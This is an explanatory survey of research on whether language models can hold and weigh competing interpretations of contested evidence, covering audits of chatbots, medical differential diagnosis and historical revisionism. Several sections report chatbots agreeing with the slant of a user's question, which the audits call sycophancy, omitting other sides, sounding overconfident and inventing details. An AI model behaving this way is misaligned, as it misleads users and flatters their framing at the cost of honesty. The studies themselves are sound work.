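# Whether language models can hold and compare competing interpretations of contested evidence

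## What does it mean to hold and compare competing interpretations?

An interpretation is an account of what a body of evidence shows. Evidence is contested when informed people interpret it in more than one defensible way. Historians, doctors, judges and scientists often work with such evidence. Two careful doctors, for example, can look at the same symptoms and suspect different diseases. A careful person keeps the competing interpretations in mind, judges how well each explains the evidence, and revises that judgement when new evidence appears.

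Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now answer many questions whose evidence is contested. Whether they can hold and compare competing readings of that evidence depends partly on what "holding" a reading would mean for a machine. Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, attributes understanding only to people, who interpret from within a history and a tradition, and treats a model's outputs as candidate readings for a person to accept or reject. The practical question can be answered without deciding whether models understand, because an observer can check whether they present the defensible readings, give each a sensible weight, and change those weights when they should.

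### How a language model produces text

A language model works from left to right, using the text so far to compute a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. A separate step picks a token and adds it to the text, and the calculation repeats. *Large Language Models*, a set of Stanford textbook slides, gives the example "So long and thanks for", where the next word is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. Greedy decoding, the simplest rule for picking a token, always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so it would pick "the" about a third of the time.

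A model always has several options for the next word, but a spread over words is a poor guide to a spread over interpretations. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) point out in *U-Space* that the probability of a passage depends on its length and wording, and that many different passages convey the same conclusion. Picking a token also discards information. If a model's probabilities favour three interpretations in the ratio five to three to two, greedy decoding would print the leading one every time. Sampling would vary the interpretation between conversations, but each reader would still see only one. A single answer contains all three only if the model writes a text that mentions them, and training determines how likely it is to do that.

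Training has two main stages, pre-training and post-training. Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024), which the company has since replaced, says that in pre-training the model processes large amounts of text until it can predict the next word. In post-training, the model generates several responses to a prompt, human reviewers rate them for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and reinforcement learning makes the better-rated kind of response more likely. Developers also train the model on examples of good answers. Anthropic now also uses a written constitution in training, which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude. Post-training therefore strongly influences whether the model responds to a question about a disputed event with one sentence, a list of possibilities or a question in return.

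### Four situations that call for different answers

A model can be uncertain because the question has two meanings, because its sources contradict each other, because the evidence is too thin, or because it never learned a fact that people know. These causes are easy to confuse, since each can produce the same hesitant answer.

*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) defines a question as ambiguous if it has valid answers that cannot all hold under a single interpretation. "Capital of Georgia" is ambiguous because Tbilisi is right for the country and Atlanta for the US state. A request for advice on organising a desk is not ambiguous, because its many good answers are compatible.

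Ambiguity tends to disappear once someone spells out the possible meanings. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) collected sentences such as "John and Anna are married", which may mean that they are married to each other or that each has a spouse. Nine crowdworkers judged whether a second sentence followed from the ambiguous one, contradicted it or did neither. Their agreement was barely above chance, at 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.67 when the researchers substituted versions that spelled out one meaning, which suggests that the workers had mostly been disagreeing about what the words meant. Historians who dispute the fall of a town, by contrast, can agree on exactly what the question means and still disagree about the answer.

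Sources can disagree even when the question is clear, but not every disagreement makes the evidence contested. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) paired 458 search queries with the web pages found for each, and expert annotators classified how the pages related. For 115 queries, the pages gave incompatible opinions or research findings, such as on whether fasting benefits people with diabetes. For 62, some pages were out of date, such as those counting known exoplanets, and a good answer follows the newer ones. Another 115 only looked like disputes, such as whether public transport is better than driving, which depends on the city. The annotators distinguished these from real conflicts by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all the sources.

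For true disagreements, Cattan and colleagues want an answer to summarise the viewpoints neutrally. That works when the sides have comparable support. When ten sound trials contradict one poor one, a neutral summary creates false balance by presenting a weakly supported view as equal to a strongly supported one.

Sources can agree perfectly and still provide too little evidence to settle a question. Xu and Guan (2026), in *SILICA*, built a test around tiny invented languages in which they could prove when this happens. Their worked example starts with 256 possible languages. A stated rule cuts them to 128, and three dictionary entries cut them to 16. In all 16, "helu" means "fox", so the meaning of that word is settled. But eight of them start a sentence with its subject and eight with its verb, so the word order remains open, even though every clue is true and none contradicts another. Xu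 and Guan argue that the right response to the word-order question is to state that the evidence does not determine the answer, which is different from guessing with less confidence. Confidence concerns the model's chance of being right, while underdetermination depends on the evidence, the question and the hypotheses being considered.

Models had trouble distinguishing evidence that settles a question from evidence that leaves it open. Xu and Guan tested open models of up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) without letting them write out their reasoning. The models that kept to the required format gave answers about as often when the evidence left the matter open as when it settled it. A 235-billion-parameter model that could reason in writing did better, but fully solved only 11 of 192 groups of linked problems. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large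 Language Models* (2026) describes one way such failures happen. When rankings were too incomplete to settle a question, models filled the gap with an unstated assumption, for instance by completing a partial list in alphabetical order. An explicit "uncertain" option stopped this in some settings but not in others, so the answer format was not the only cause.

A model may simply never have learned a settled fact, such as the date of a minor treaty. It should then look the date up or admit that it doesn't know. Giving three candidate dates with percentages attached would wrongly suggest that historians disagree about the date.

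A low confidence score might mean that the model should search, that any of several answers will do, or that the user should clarify, and the score alone cannot show which. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) demonstrates this with 539 matched sets of questions. Each set has a version with one right answer, a version with several acceptable answers ("name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and a version missing so much context that the only sensible reply is to ask what the user means. The study tested 16 ways of scoring uncertainty on five models, and on average every one did worse when the uncertainty no longer came only from the model's lack of knowledge. The largest drop came from asking models to state their own confidence. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of good answers above bad ones, this method scored 0.61 on single-answer questions and 0.26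 on questions with several acceptable answers.

Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, put part of this into mathematics. They compare a model's probabilities for the next token, P, with those of an ideal model that lacks no knowledge or skill, P*:

total uncertainty = H(P*) + KL(P* ‖ P)

H(P*), the entropy of the ideal distribution, measures how spread out the ideal model's probabilities are. KL(P* ‖ P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the actual model departs from the ideal one. Ignorance raises the divergence. A question with two meanings raises the entropy, because even the ideal model would divide its probability between them, and the same should hold for contested evidence. However, the formula can't be used directly as a detector, because nobody can observe P* and the entropy also includes harmless variety in phrasing.

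### Listing, weighing and revising

To hold and compare competing interpretations, a reasoner has to list the defensible ones, give each the weight it deserves, and revise those weights when new evidence arrives. Someone can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a student may be able to recite five causes of the First World War without knowing which has the best support.

Even listing interpretations can be difficult for a language model. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to write out the separate meanings of ambiguous sentences. Crowdworkers judged 32% of its attempts correct, compared with about 90% of the versions in the dataset, which linguists had annotated. GPT-4 is long out of date, but one failure the researchers noticed is still a useful example. Given "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams", ChatGPT repeated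 the sentence twice, adding once that he therefore follows his dreams and once that he does not. This gives two different outcomes but doesn't identify the phrase that has two meanings.

Bayes' rule is the standard tool for weighing and revising interpretations. Each interpretation has a prior, its probability before the new evidence, and a likelihood, the probability of finding that evidence if the interpretation were true. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood, then dividing by the sum of these products so that the results add up to 1, gives the updated probabilities. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) models human reasoning this way. In its model, people hold several competing hypotheses at once, with priors that favour short descriptions and likelihoods that favour a good match to the data.

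In an invented example, archaeologists excavating a town find a burnt layer that may mark an attack, an accidental fire or an earthquake. They then find arrowheads in the layer, and later notice that the walls all fell in one direction.

| Reading | Prior | Likelihood of arrowheads | After arrowheads | Likelihood of walls fallen one way | After walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
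| Accidental fire | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| Earthquake | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.7 | 0.47 |

For the arrowheads, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.24, 0.08 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.36, gives 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. Repeating this with the walls gives 0.40, 0.13 and 0.47. Earthquake has moved from last place to first, and no reading exceeds one half. A report written after the arrowheads, giving attack a two-in-three chance, would have looked sound but misled its readers.

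If the team had found the walls first, the figure for an earthquake would have been 0.64, and a hasty report would have been wrong in the opposite direction. The final figures are the same in either order, so which trench the team opened first affects only the conclusions of someone who stops early.

The weight of evidence is how far a find shifts the odds between two readings, measured by the ratio of its likelihoods under each. Arrowheads are three times as probable under attack as under earthquake, so they move the odds of attack against earthquake from 2:1 to 6:1. The walls are seven times as probable under earthquake, which brings the odds to 6:7. The arrowheads don't shift the odds between accident and earthquake, because their likelihood is 0.2 under both. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applies the same measure to language models, tracking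 how far each new piece of evidence moves their stated probabilities.

Correct arithmetic doesn't show that the judgements behind it are right. Archaeologists might dispute the 0.7. Multiplying by the second likelihood also assumes that the arrowheads and the fallen walls are independent under each reading. And the list of readings has to be complete. If an earthquake struck during a siege but the table omits that reading, no evidence can raise its probability.

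### Where to look for the readings

The obvious place to look for competing interpretations is the text of the model's answer, which is all that most users see. A researcher can also ask the model to state probabilities. The model writes these numbers token by token, like any other text, so a stated "70%" is not a readout of its internal next-token probabilities. Researchers who work on calibration study whether such figures match how often the answers are right.

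The last place a model could hold interpretations is its internal states, the lists of numbers it computes to produce each token. Braun and colleagues compared these states across pairs of prompts that induced different kinds of doubt, and translated the differences into words. Conflicting evidence produced words such as "controversial" and "contentious", missing information produced "cannot" and "unable", and ambiguity produced "ambiguous". *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (2026) estimates two signals from internal states, one for insufficient knowledge and one for ambiguity or conflict, and proposes a document search when the first is high. Some of the distinctions among the four situations therefore have counterparts inside models, but a signal for conflict is much less than a set of interpretations with a weight for each.

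A model's judgement of a question can be inconsistent with its answer. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models recognise many questions as ambiguous when asked to judge them, yet rarely ask for clarification when they have to answer. A researcher who read only the answers would conclude that the models had missed the ambiguity, and one who read only the judgements would conclude that they handle it well.

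### Keeping the alternatives apart in an answer

Drawing on hermeneutics, the philosophy of interpretation, Razeghi proposes that a system output an explicit interpretation set whenever the evidence permits more than one reading. This is meant to counter "interpretive collapse", in which people and a model settle too quickly on one framing and suppress the rest.

A set of competing interpretations lists at least two separately. Two interpretations are distinct only if they differ in a conclusion that matters to the user, in the evidence they cite, or in the conditions they adopt, such as a legal jurisdiction or a time period. Each interpretation opens with a sentence or two stating its conditions and assumptions. Every claim in it is either supported by a precise citation or marked as uncertain or as an extrapolation. An interpretation with neither supporting evidence nor stated conditions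 is listed as a hypothesis, visibly below the others. For a burnt town, one interpretation might read "Attack, assuming that the arrowheads date from the fire and not from an earlier armoury", and another "Earthquake, assuming that the walls fell at the time of the fire and not centuries later". A reader who knows something about the date of the arrowheads can then see which interpretation it affects.

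A companion tool, the ambiguity register, lists the exact points that the evidence or wording leaves open, with at least two compatible readings of each. ChatGPT's two versions of the sentence about the mother's advice would count as distinct alternatives because their conclusions differ, but they would not meet the register's requirement that the system identify the ambiguous phrase.

The proposal is conceptual, and Razeghi reports no experiment on whether such answers improve anyone's judgement. The answers would also be long, and a page of labels and status tags could easily become the "false transparency" that Razeghi warns against elsewhere in the paper, a mass of explanation that looks open but does not help the reader to challenge anything. Another gap is that the set does not require a probability for each reading, although it records how well the evidence supports each claim. Razeghi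 would also let a system decline to rank interpretations when the ranking depends on contested values. That is reasonable for a dispute about values, but in the case of the burnt town, a reader given three labelled readings without their probabilities of 0.40, 0.13 and 0.47 could suppose that an accident was as likely as an earthquake.

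## How often do chatbots present one conclusion where several are open?

Measuring how often chatbots leave out a defensible position requires disputed questions and a rule for deciding when an answer has omitted a side. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides both for AI products that search the web and cite what they find. Some of these products reply with a short summary, while others have a "deep research" mode that searches in many steps and then writes a long report.

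### Debate questions

The test includes 168 debate questions on topics from ProCon, a nonpartisan website that sets out the arguments on public controversies. Each question leans to one side, for example "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The researchers used browser scripts to ask the questions to OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and two AI search services, Perplexity and YouChat. They used the public version of each product, so they got the kind of answer an ordinary user would see.

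GPT-5 then judged the answers, splitting each into statements and sorting these into ones that agreed with the slant of the question, ones that disagreed, and neutral ones. Venkit and colleagues count an answer as one-sided unless it contains both agreeing and disagreeing statements. They count it as overconfident if it is one-sided and its tone also gets the top score on a five-point confidence scale.

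The table gives the results as of 27 August 2025. The two columns on the right cover the 168 debate questions. The other two cover all 303 questions in the test, including 135 that specialists asked about their own fields.

| Product and mode | Statements per answer | Relevant statements | One-sided | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 141.6 | 87.5% | 54.7% | 15.2% |
| YouChat, deep research | 52.7 | 45.5% | 63.1% | 19.6% |
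| Perplexity, deep research | 30.1 | 22.5% | 63.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5, web search | 34.9 | 41.1% | 69.7% | 16.4% |
| Gemini, deep research | 23.9 | 12.4% | 80.1% | 11.2% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 36.7 | 13.2% | 94.8% | 0.0% |

Every product gave one-sided answers to more than half of the debate questions. Switching GPT-5 from web search to deep research made its answers four times as long and cut the one-sided share from 69.7% to 54.7%. Venkit and colleagues treat a share of 40% or more as problematic, a threshold they drew from an earlier study of users.

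The scoring rule counts a report with 140 statements in favour of a ban and one against it as two-sided, so the share of answers that give one side nearly all the space is probably higher than the table shows. The rule also counts an answer made up entirely of neutral statements as one-sided, because it contains neither agreement nor disagreement. This may explain part of Copilot's 94.8% one-sided rate. Its average answer had only about five statements relevant to the question, and none of its one-sided answers sounded fully confident, so they don't read like advocacy.

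The labels are less certain than the decimal places suggest. Two human annotators rated the confidence of 100 answers, and the judge's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.72. Venkit and colleagues report no such figure for the pro-and-con labels that determine the one-sidedness score.

In every product, fewer than a third of the one-sided answers had the most confident tone, so leaving out a side was a much more common fault than overconfidence. A softer tone does little to help a reader who needs the missing side, since "some experts disagree" does not explain what those experts think or why.

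Venkit and colleagues asked GPT-5's deep-research mode why we should ban bottled water, and separately why we should not. Each report mostly argued for the side in its question. The report against a ban cited life-cycle analyses in which bottled water had the smallest environmental footprint of any packaged drink, and a university where 8.5% more plastic bottles entered the waste stream after a ban. The deep-research mode could evidently find material for both sides, but a user who asked only one of the questions would have seen mainly one side.

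Venkit and colleagues call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whatever view the user seems to hold. A more charitable explanation is that someone who asks why we should ban bottled water may want only the arguments for a ban, as a student preparing for a debate would. The test cannot distinguish sycophancy from a literal response to the request. Many of the topics, such as whether zoos should exist, also depend on values as much as on evidence. The percentages therefore measure only indirectly how these products handle contested evidence.

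The questions and scoring rules come from an earlier audit, *Search Engines in an AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024), which covered You.com, Perplexity and BingChat as they were in August 2024. Between 50% and 80% of their answers to the debate questions were one-sided. Perplexity gave one-sided answers most often even though it wrote the longest answers, so length alone did not ensure that both sides were covered. More than 90% of its answers sounded very confident, on both debate and technical questions, while the other two sounded less confident on debate questions than on technical ones.

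The two audits don't establish a trend, because the deep-research modes are different products from the 2024 search engines. The 2025 paper also reports on the ordinary search modes of the same three services, but several of its figures match the 2024 ones exactly, including an average of 18.8 statements per Perplexity answer, so some of those results may have been carried over from 2024.

The 2024 audit also suggests why users have trouble catching one-sided agreement. Venkit and colleagues watched 21 specialists use the three AI products and Google. With Google, participants hovered over about 12 results per search and opened nearly four. With the AI products, they hovered over about two citations and opened about one. They opened an average of 0.5 sources when the question matched their own opinion, compared with 1.7 when it went against their opinion.

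### Everyday and health questions

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, covers a wider mix of questions, from simple facts to disputed civic topics such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. For ten weeks, the charity's fact checkers and data scientists put the same questions to leading chatbots every day, then annotated the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. They assessed the answers for factual accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance.

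The results were better than one might expect from the debate figures. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. However, when the correct answer depended on which of the UK's four nations the user lived in, several chatbots gave one broad answer, presenting one nation's rules as if they applied everywhere.

These questions are ambiguous, like "Capital of Georgia", but the evidence behind them isn't contested. A chatbot can fix its answer by saying which nation it applies to or asking the user which one they mean. Full Fact also found chatbots presenting old figures or policies as current. Listing more interpretations would not correct those errors, because the chatbot lacks the newer fact.

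Asking a chatbot the same question every day can expose inconsistencies that a single test would miss. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in a handful of cases, including a chatbot that abandoned a coherent answer altogether. When a chatbot's answers differ materially from day to day, a user who asks once has no sign that another answer was likely.

Confident wording is also common in answers about health. BMJ Future Health (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked five chatbots a total of 250 questions. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. Their answers sounded confident throughout, with few caveats, and they refused only two questions. If the quality of the answers varies by topic but the tone doesn't, users cannot use the tone to judge which answers to doubt. The test did not measure whether the chatbots left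 out defensible alternatives, so it is evidence of poor calibration in tone but provides little evidence about one-sidedness.

### Differential diagnosis

Medicine offers a more direct test, because doctors routinely write down competing interpretations in a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (*JAMA Network Open*, April 2026), Rao, Esmail and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work.

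The models received each case in stages, starting with basics such as the patient's age, sex and symptoms and moving on to findings from the physical examination and the laboratory. Along the way, they answered questions about possible diagnoses, useful tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. A model that got the possible diagnoses wrong still received the information for the next stage. Each model worked through every case three times.

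*AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reports that every model fell short on the differential diagnosis in more than 80% of attempts. But with full information, each model named the correct final diagnosis in more than 90% of attempts. The two figures come from different scoring rules, so they are not on the same scale.

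The 80% is a failure rate, which Rao and colleagues define as the share of questions a model did not answer fully correctly. The questions asked for every option that applied. The models answered in their own words, and medical students matched the answers to the options in the manual's answer key. A response got full credit only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one.

HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* reports that the failure rate for final diagnosis was below 40% under the same strict rule. If that rate was close to 40%, it would not fit well with a success rate of more than 90%, unless the success rate includes partial credit. Peter Attia MD's *Clinical performance of AI models*, a commentary on the study, puts accuracy on the differential questions at about 75% when incomplete answers can receive partial credit.

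| Scoring rule | Differential diagnosis | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, with partial credit | about 75% | more than 90% |
| Answers not fully correct | more than 80% | less than 40% |

How much worse the models did on differentials than on final diagnoses depends heavily on the scoring rule. The press release reports 90% success on final diagnoses and less than 20% on differentials, a difference of at least 70 percentage points, but those figures use different rules. Applying the strict rule to both stages gives a difference of more than 40 points, while allowing partial credit for both gives about 20. A statistical model in the study gives a similar figure, with accuracy 21 points lower on differential questions than on final diagnoses. The models were worse at differentials, but the strict rule exaggerates the difference, and mixing the rules exaggerates it further.

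A hypothetical calculation shows how the strict rule has this effect. Suppose that each question has six options and that a model judges each one independently. A model that judges 75% of options correctly gets all six right with probability 0.75⁶, or 18%, so it fails 82% of the time. With 92% accuracy, the probability rises to 0.92⁶, or 61%, and the model fails 39% of the time. These failure rates are close to the reported ones, although real questions vary in their number of options and real mistakes tend to occur together.

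The failure rate also can't show that the models settled on one answer too early, although Rao and colleagues interpret the results that way, contrasting the models with doctors who preserve uncertainty and refine their lists as they learn more. A model would fail if it named only one of six correct conditions, but it would also fail if it named five, or if it named all six and added a seventh that the answer key excludes. In the last two cases, the model has kept many possibilities open. To find premature narrowing, researchers would need to count omissions and additions separately.

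Rao and colleagues also introduced a summary score, PrIME-LLM, which they designed to penalise uneven performance. They plot a model's accuracy on five types of question along five axes, join the points into a pentagon, and divide its area by that of a perfect model. If a₁ to a₅ are the accuracies in order around the plot, the score is:

(a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

A model with the same accuracy on all five types gets a PrIME-LLM score equal to the square of that accuracy, so 0.81 becomes 0.66 and 0.90 becomes 0.81. The models' overall accuracies ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, and their PrIME-LLM scores from 0.64 to 0.78. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from multiplying accuracies together, and only a little from weak performance on differentials.

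GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4 were among the strongest performers in the study. Models optimised for reasoning had an average PrIME-LLM score of 0.76, compared with 0.67 for the others. Rao and colleagues left optional reasoning settings and web search switched off, so the results show baseline performance rather than the best these models could do.

They also did not compare the models with doctors. A clinician who listed conditions from memory might also miss one item on the answer key, or add one that a colleague would accept. Peter Attia MD cites a 2026 study by Brodeur and colleagues in *Science*, in which OpenAI's o1-preview matched or exceeded physicians in six experiments, some of them on real emergency cases. The model's advantage was greatest at early triage, when doctors have the least information. This is some evidence against the idea that models are weakest,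 relative to people, at the open-ended start of a case.

### History and archaeology

Archaeologists often have to choose between several accounts of the same remains, so their field seems a good place to look for one-sided answers. Magnani and Clindaniel (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Interpretation of the Past*, compared AI-generated text and images of Neanderthal life with published research. They found that the AI material matched the research poorly and reflected dated knowledge and cultural anachronisms.

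The systems Magnani and Clindaniel tested were already old when their paper came out. They began in 2023, using GPT-3.5 for text and DALL-E 3 for images, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New study finds AI depictions of Neanderthals are outdated and wrong*. They wrote four image prompts, two of which asked for a scene based on expert knowledge, and ran each 100 times. They compared the results with 2,063 scholarly abstracts from 1923 to 2023. The Debrief's *AI Is Rewriting Human History* reports that the text most resembled the literature of the early 1960s.

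This is evidence of outdated knowledge, not of one-sidedness. A chatbot's text would resemble the literature of the 1960s whether it presented one theory from 1962 or compared three. The remedy is also different, because a model that relies on old research needs newer research before it can compare current interpretations. A single picture can hardly show that archaeologists disagree, because anyone who draws a Neanderthal camp has to choose one kind of clothing and one way of living. A hundred pictures from the same prompt could reveal whether the system varies its choices, but a user who asks for one picture would not see the variation.

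Some historical disputes call for one conclusion. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) covers 500 events from 45 countries and regions, each with an account that reflects mainstream scholarship and a revisionist account that a government or ideological movement has promoted. One example is the Kyshtym disaster of 1957, when a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Soviet Union. Officials said nothing or called it a small industrial accident.

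A test that rewards balance would give the wrong result here. An answer that gave the official denial as much space as the explosion would pass as two-sided under the rule in the debate audits. Ortu and colleagues instead treat it as false balance, one of the ways an answer can depart from the factual account. Their scale distinguishes false balance from endorsing the revisionist account outright and from softening or omitting the worst facts.

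The researchers tested five medium-sized models with neutral requests in 11 formats, including plain questions, museum labels and policy briefs. Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether each response was closer to the factual account. The share of responses that were not closer to it ranged from 10.6% for Grok-3-mini to 31.6% for Mistral-7B. When the researchers asked for the revisionist version, the share rose to between 80.7% and 96.9%. These higher shares show how far a user's framing can change the answer, but not what a model would write without that instruction.

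These figures count several kinds of fault together. In one museum label for the Kyshtym disaster, for example, the model invented a dam breach that killed hundreds of people, which matches neither account. Ortu and colleagues compiled the accounts without directly involving professional historians, so the dataset is better suited to comparing models than to settling what happened.

### How the wording changes the answer

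Pelevina and Mervaala (2026), in *Whose story wins?*, come closest to testing whether chatbots present rival interpretations of history. They questioned ChatGPT (then running GPT-5), DeepSeek (from China) and Mistral's Le Chat (from France) about climate policy, colonialism and security in the Nordic countries. They did this in August 2025 and again between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked in Finnish, Swedish and English, and varied the wording to see which version of the past each chatbot would present.

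Two of their questions differed mainly in one verb. When they asked how NATO's growing presence undermines the security of Indigenous peoples, most responses described environmental damage, military land use and the neglect of local voices. When they asked how it improves that security, ChatGPT and Mistral wrote about better infrastructure, healthcare and communications. DeepSeek remained critical, in line with the Chinese government's position. The two Western chatbots adopted the premise of each question, much as GPT-5 did with bottled water.

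When Pelevina and Mervaala instead typed a bare claim, "Finland's accession to NATO was a mistake," the same chatbots called it subjective or political, asked for the user's opinion, or listed arguments for and against. Although the researchers had not asked for a comparison, some answers set out two interpretations of Finnish history, one in which joining NATO was the natural continuation of a long trajectory and another in which it was an abrupt break brought on by Russia's actions. These answers came much closer to holding competing interpretations of the same events.

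A question that begins with "how" or "why" usually has a built-in premise that the chatbot is expected to support, whereas a bare claim leaves the chatbot free to assess it. The debate questions in DeepTRACE are leading in this way, so its rates of 55% to 95% are probably higher than the same products would have shown on neutral questions such as "Should we ban bottled water?" The rates are a fair estimate for cases where a user's wording already favours one side, but the audits don't measure how often people word their questions that way.

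The wording of a question can also bias the answer when the user has no side in mind. In their first round, Pelevina and Mervaala asked who was most responsible for obstructing climate policy, and the chatbots criticised oil and forestry companies. In the second round, they asked about the "responsibility" of the Finnish forest industry and the Norwegian oil industry. The chatbots largely repeated the industries' own account of steady progress towards sustainability, and criticism appeared only in isolated phrases. The Swedish prompts used the word *ansvarstagande*, literally the taking of responsibility, which suggests a good record. A user who wanted a neutral overview might not notice that suggestion or the missing criticism.

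Sámi and other Indigenous perspectives were also largely absent unless a prompt mentioned Indigenous peoples, even on subjects where they were relevant, such as NATO enlargement and the oil industry. This omission is harder to classify. The chatbots could produce those perspectives when asked, so they did not simply lack the information.

An answer that lists many actors can still hide the differences between them. Some responses listed Indigenous peoples alongside oil companies as obstructors of climate policy without weighting them, despite their very different power and roles. ChatGPT sometimes graded countries from 1 to 10 on their responsibility but cited no source, so readers could not check the grades.

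Pelevina and Mervaala's study is qualitative. They did not compare the answers with a fixed baseline or calculate how often each pattern occurred, so their work is more useful for explaining the percentages in the debate audits than for adding to them. It also shows how quickly such percentages can become outdated. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing automatically between a basic version and one that reasons for longer, so two users with the same question could get answers from different models. DeepTRACE describes GPT-5 as it was that month, and Rao and colleagues finished their analysis in December 2025. The companies have since released newer models, and the old figures cannot show whether the newer models are more or less one-sided.

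Answers can vary even without a new release. DeepSeek sometimes responded to the NATO prompts with a standard statement of China's official position, occasionally in Chinese, and at other times gave an ordinary answer to prompts on the same subject. Full Fact repeated each question daily for ten weeks, which can catch that kind of variation. DeepTRACE collected one answer per question from each product, so it would have recorded only the version that appeared that day.

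## Why does training push models toward one confident answer?

If a model attributes the archaeologists' burnt town to an earthquake in some conversations and to an attack in others, each user still sees only one explanation. Every user would see all the explanations if the model compared them in each answer, even if it wrote the same comparison every time.

Most research on how training narrows a model measures variety across repeated answers. Researchers call the loss of this variety mode collapse, because the model's outputs concentrate on its most likely answer (the mode) over other plausible ones. Mode collapse is easiest to see when any answer would do. When asked for a random weekday, the model Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time, according to *Training language models for controlled stochasticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*,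 Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write stories in four languages and found that the models kept reusing the same few names, such as Elara and Elias. With an ordinary prompt, two characters picked at random from a model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average. Switching on a model's reasoning mode made no difference.

### Early words constrain later ones

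Some of the narrowing happens because models write one word at a time. A model that has begun "The town burned down when an earthquake" will probably go on to explain the earthquake. It could still add that an attack is possible, but what it has already written makes it less likely to do so.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure this with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step:

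B = exp(H / N)

Here H is the entropy of the model's whole output and N is its length in tokens. A model that chose evenly among four tokens at every step would have a branching factor of 4, and uneven probabilities would lower it. For example, a single choice among the three explanations of the burnt town, at their final probabilities of 0.47, 0.40 and 0.13, is equivalent to a choice among about 2.7 equally likely options.

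Yang and colleagues compared Llama models before and after post-training. Overall, the branching factor, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens, was two to five times lower afterward. In strongly affected models, it fell by up to a factor of ten at the opening tokens of an answer, from about 12 to 1.2. Those tokens often determine whether the answer will be a verdict or a comparison.

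The branching factor also tends to fall as an answer gets longer, even in base models, which have had no post-training. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the text a model had written so far with random tokens and let it continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model built on its own new words. Post-training adds to this narrowing by lowering the branching factor at the start and making it fall faster early on.

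New information can widen the options again. In one test, a model's branching factor rose when it received a message that an event had invalidated part of the plan it was working through, though the rise was smaller in heavily post-trained models. Changing course late can also make answers less accurate. A reasoning model's accuracy on exam questions dropped substantially when researchers made it restart from partway through its own answers.

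Since the branching factor counts tokens, a low one doesn't prove that an answer will contain only one reading.

### Raters prefer familiar text

Post-training usually includes a stage in which the model learns from people's preferences between answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this stage narrows the range of answers a model gives because the preferences contain a typicality bias. People like text that is familiar and easy to process, even when it is no more correct.

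The argument starts from the reward, the score that training tries to raise. Let p(y) be the probability that the base model gives to a response y, and u(y) the response's true quality. Zhang and colleagues use p(y) as a measure of how typical the text is, and write the reward as

r(y) = u(y) + α log p(y)

plus a noise term that is the same for every response to a prompt and so cancels out. The number α says how much raters favour typical text. Preference training then looks for the probabilities q(y) that give the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the base model. A standard result gives the best q:

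q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the values still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Substituting the reward into this formula produces a factor of exp((α/β) log p(y)), which equals p(y) raised to the power α/β. It combines with the p(y) already there:

q(y) ∝ p(y)^γ × exp(u(y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If α is above zero, then γ is above 1. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 increases the large ones relative to the small ones. When several responses are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only the power changes their relative probabilities.

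The burnt town example shows how strong this effect can be. Before any rounding, the probabilities for earthquake, attack and accident are in the ratio 7:6:2. Raising each probability to the power of 3 changes the ratio to 343:216:8.

| Reading | Original probability | After raising to the power 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Attack | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Accidental fire | 0.13 | 0.01 |

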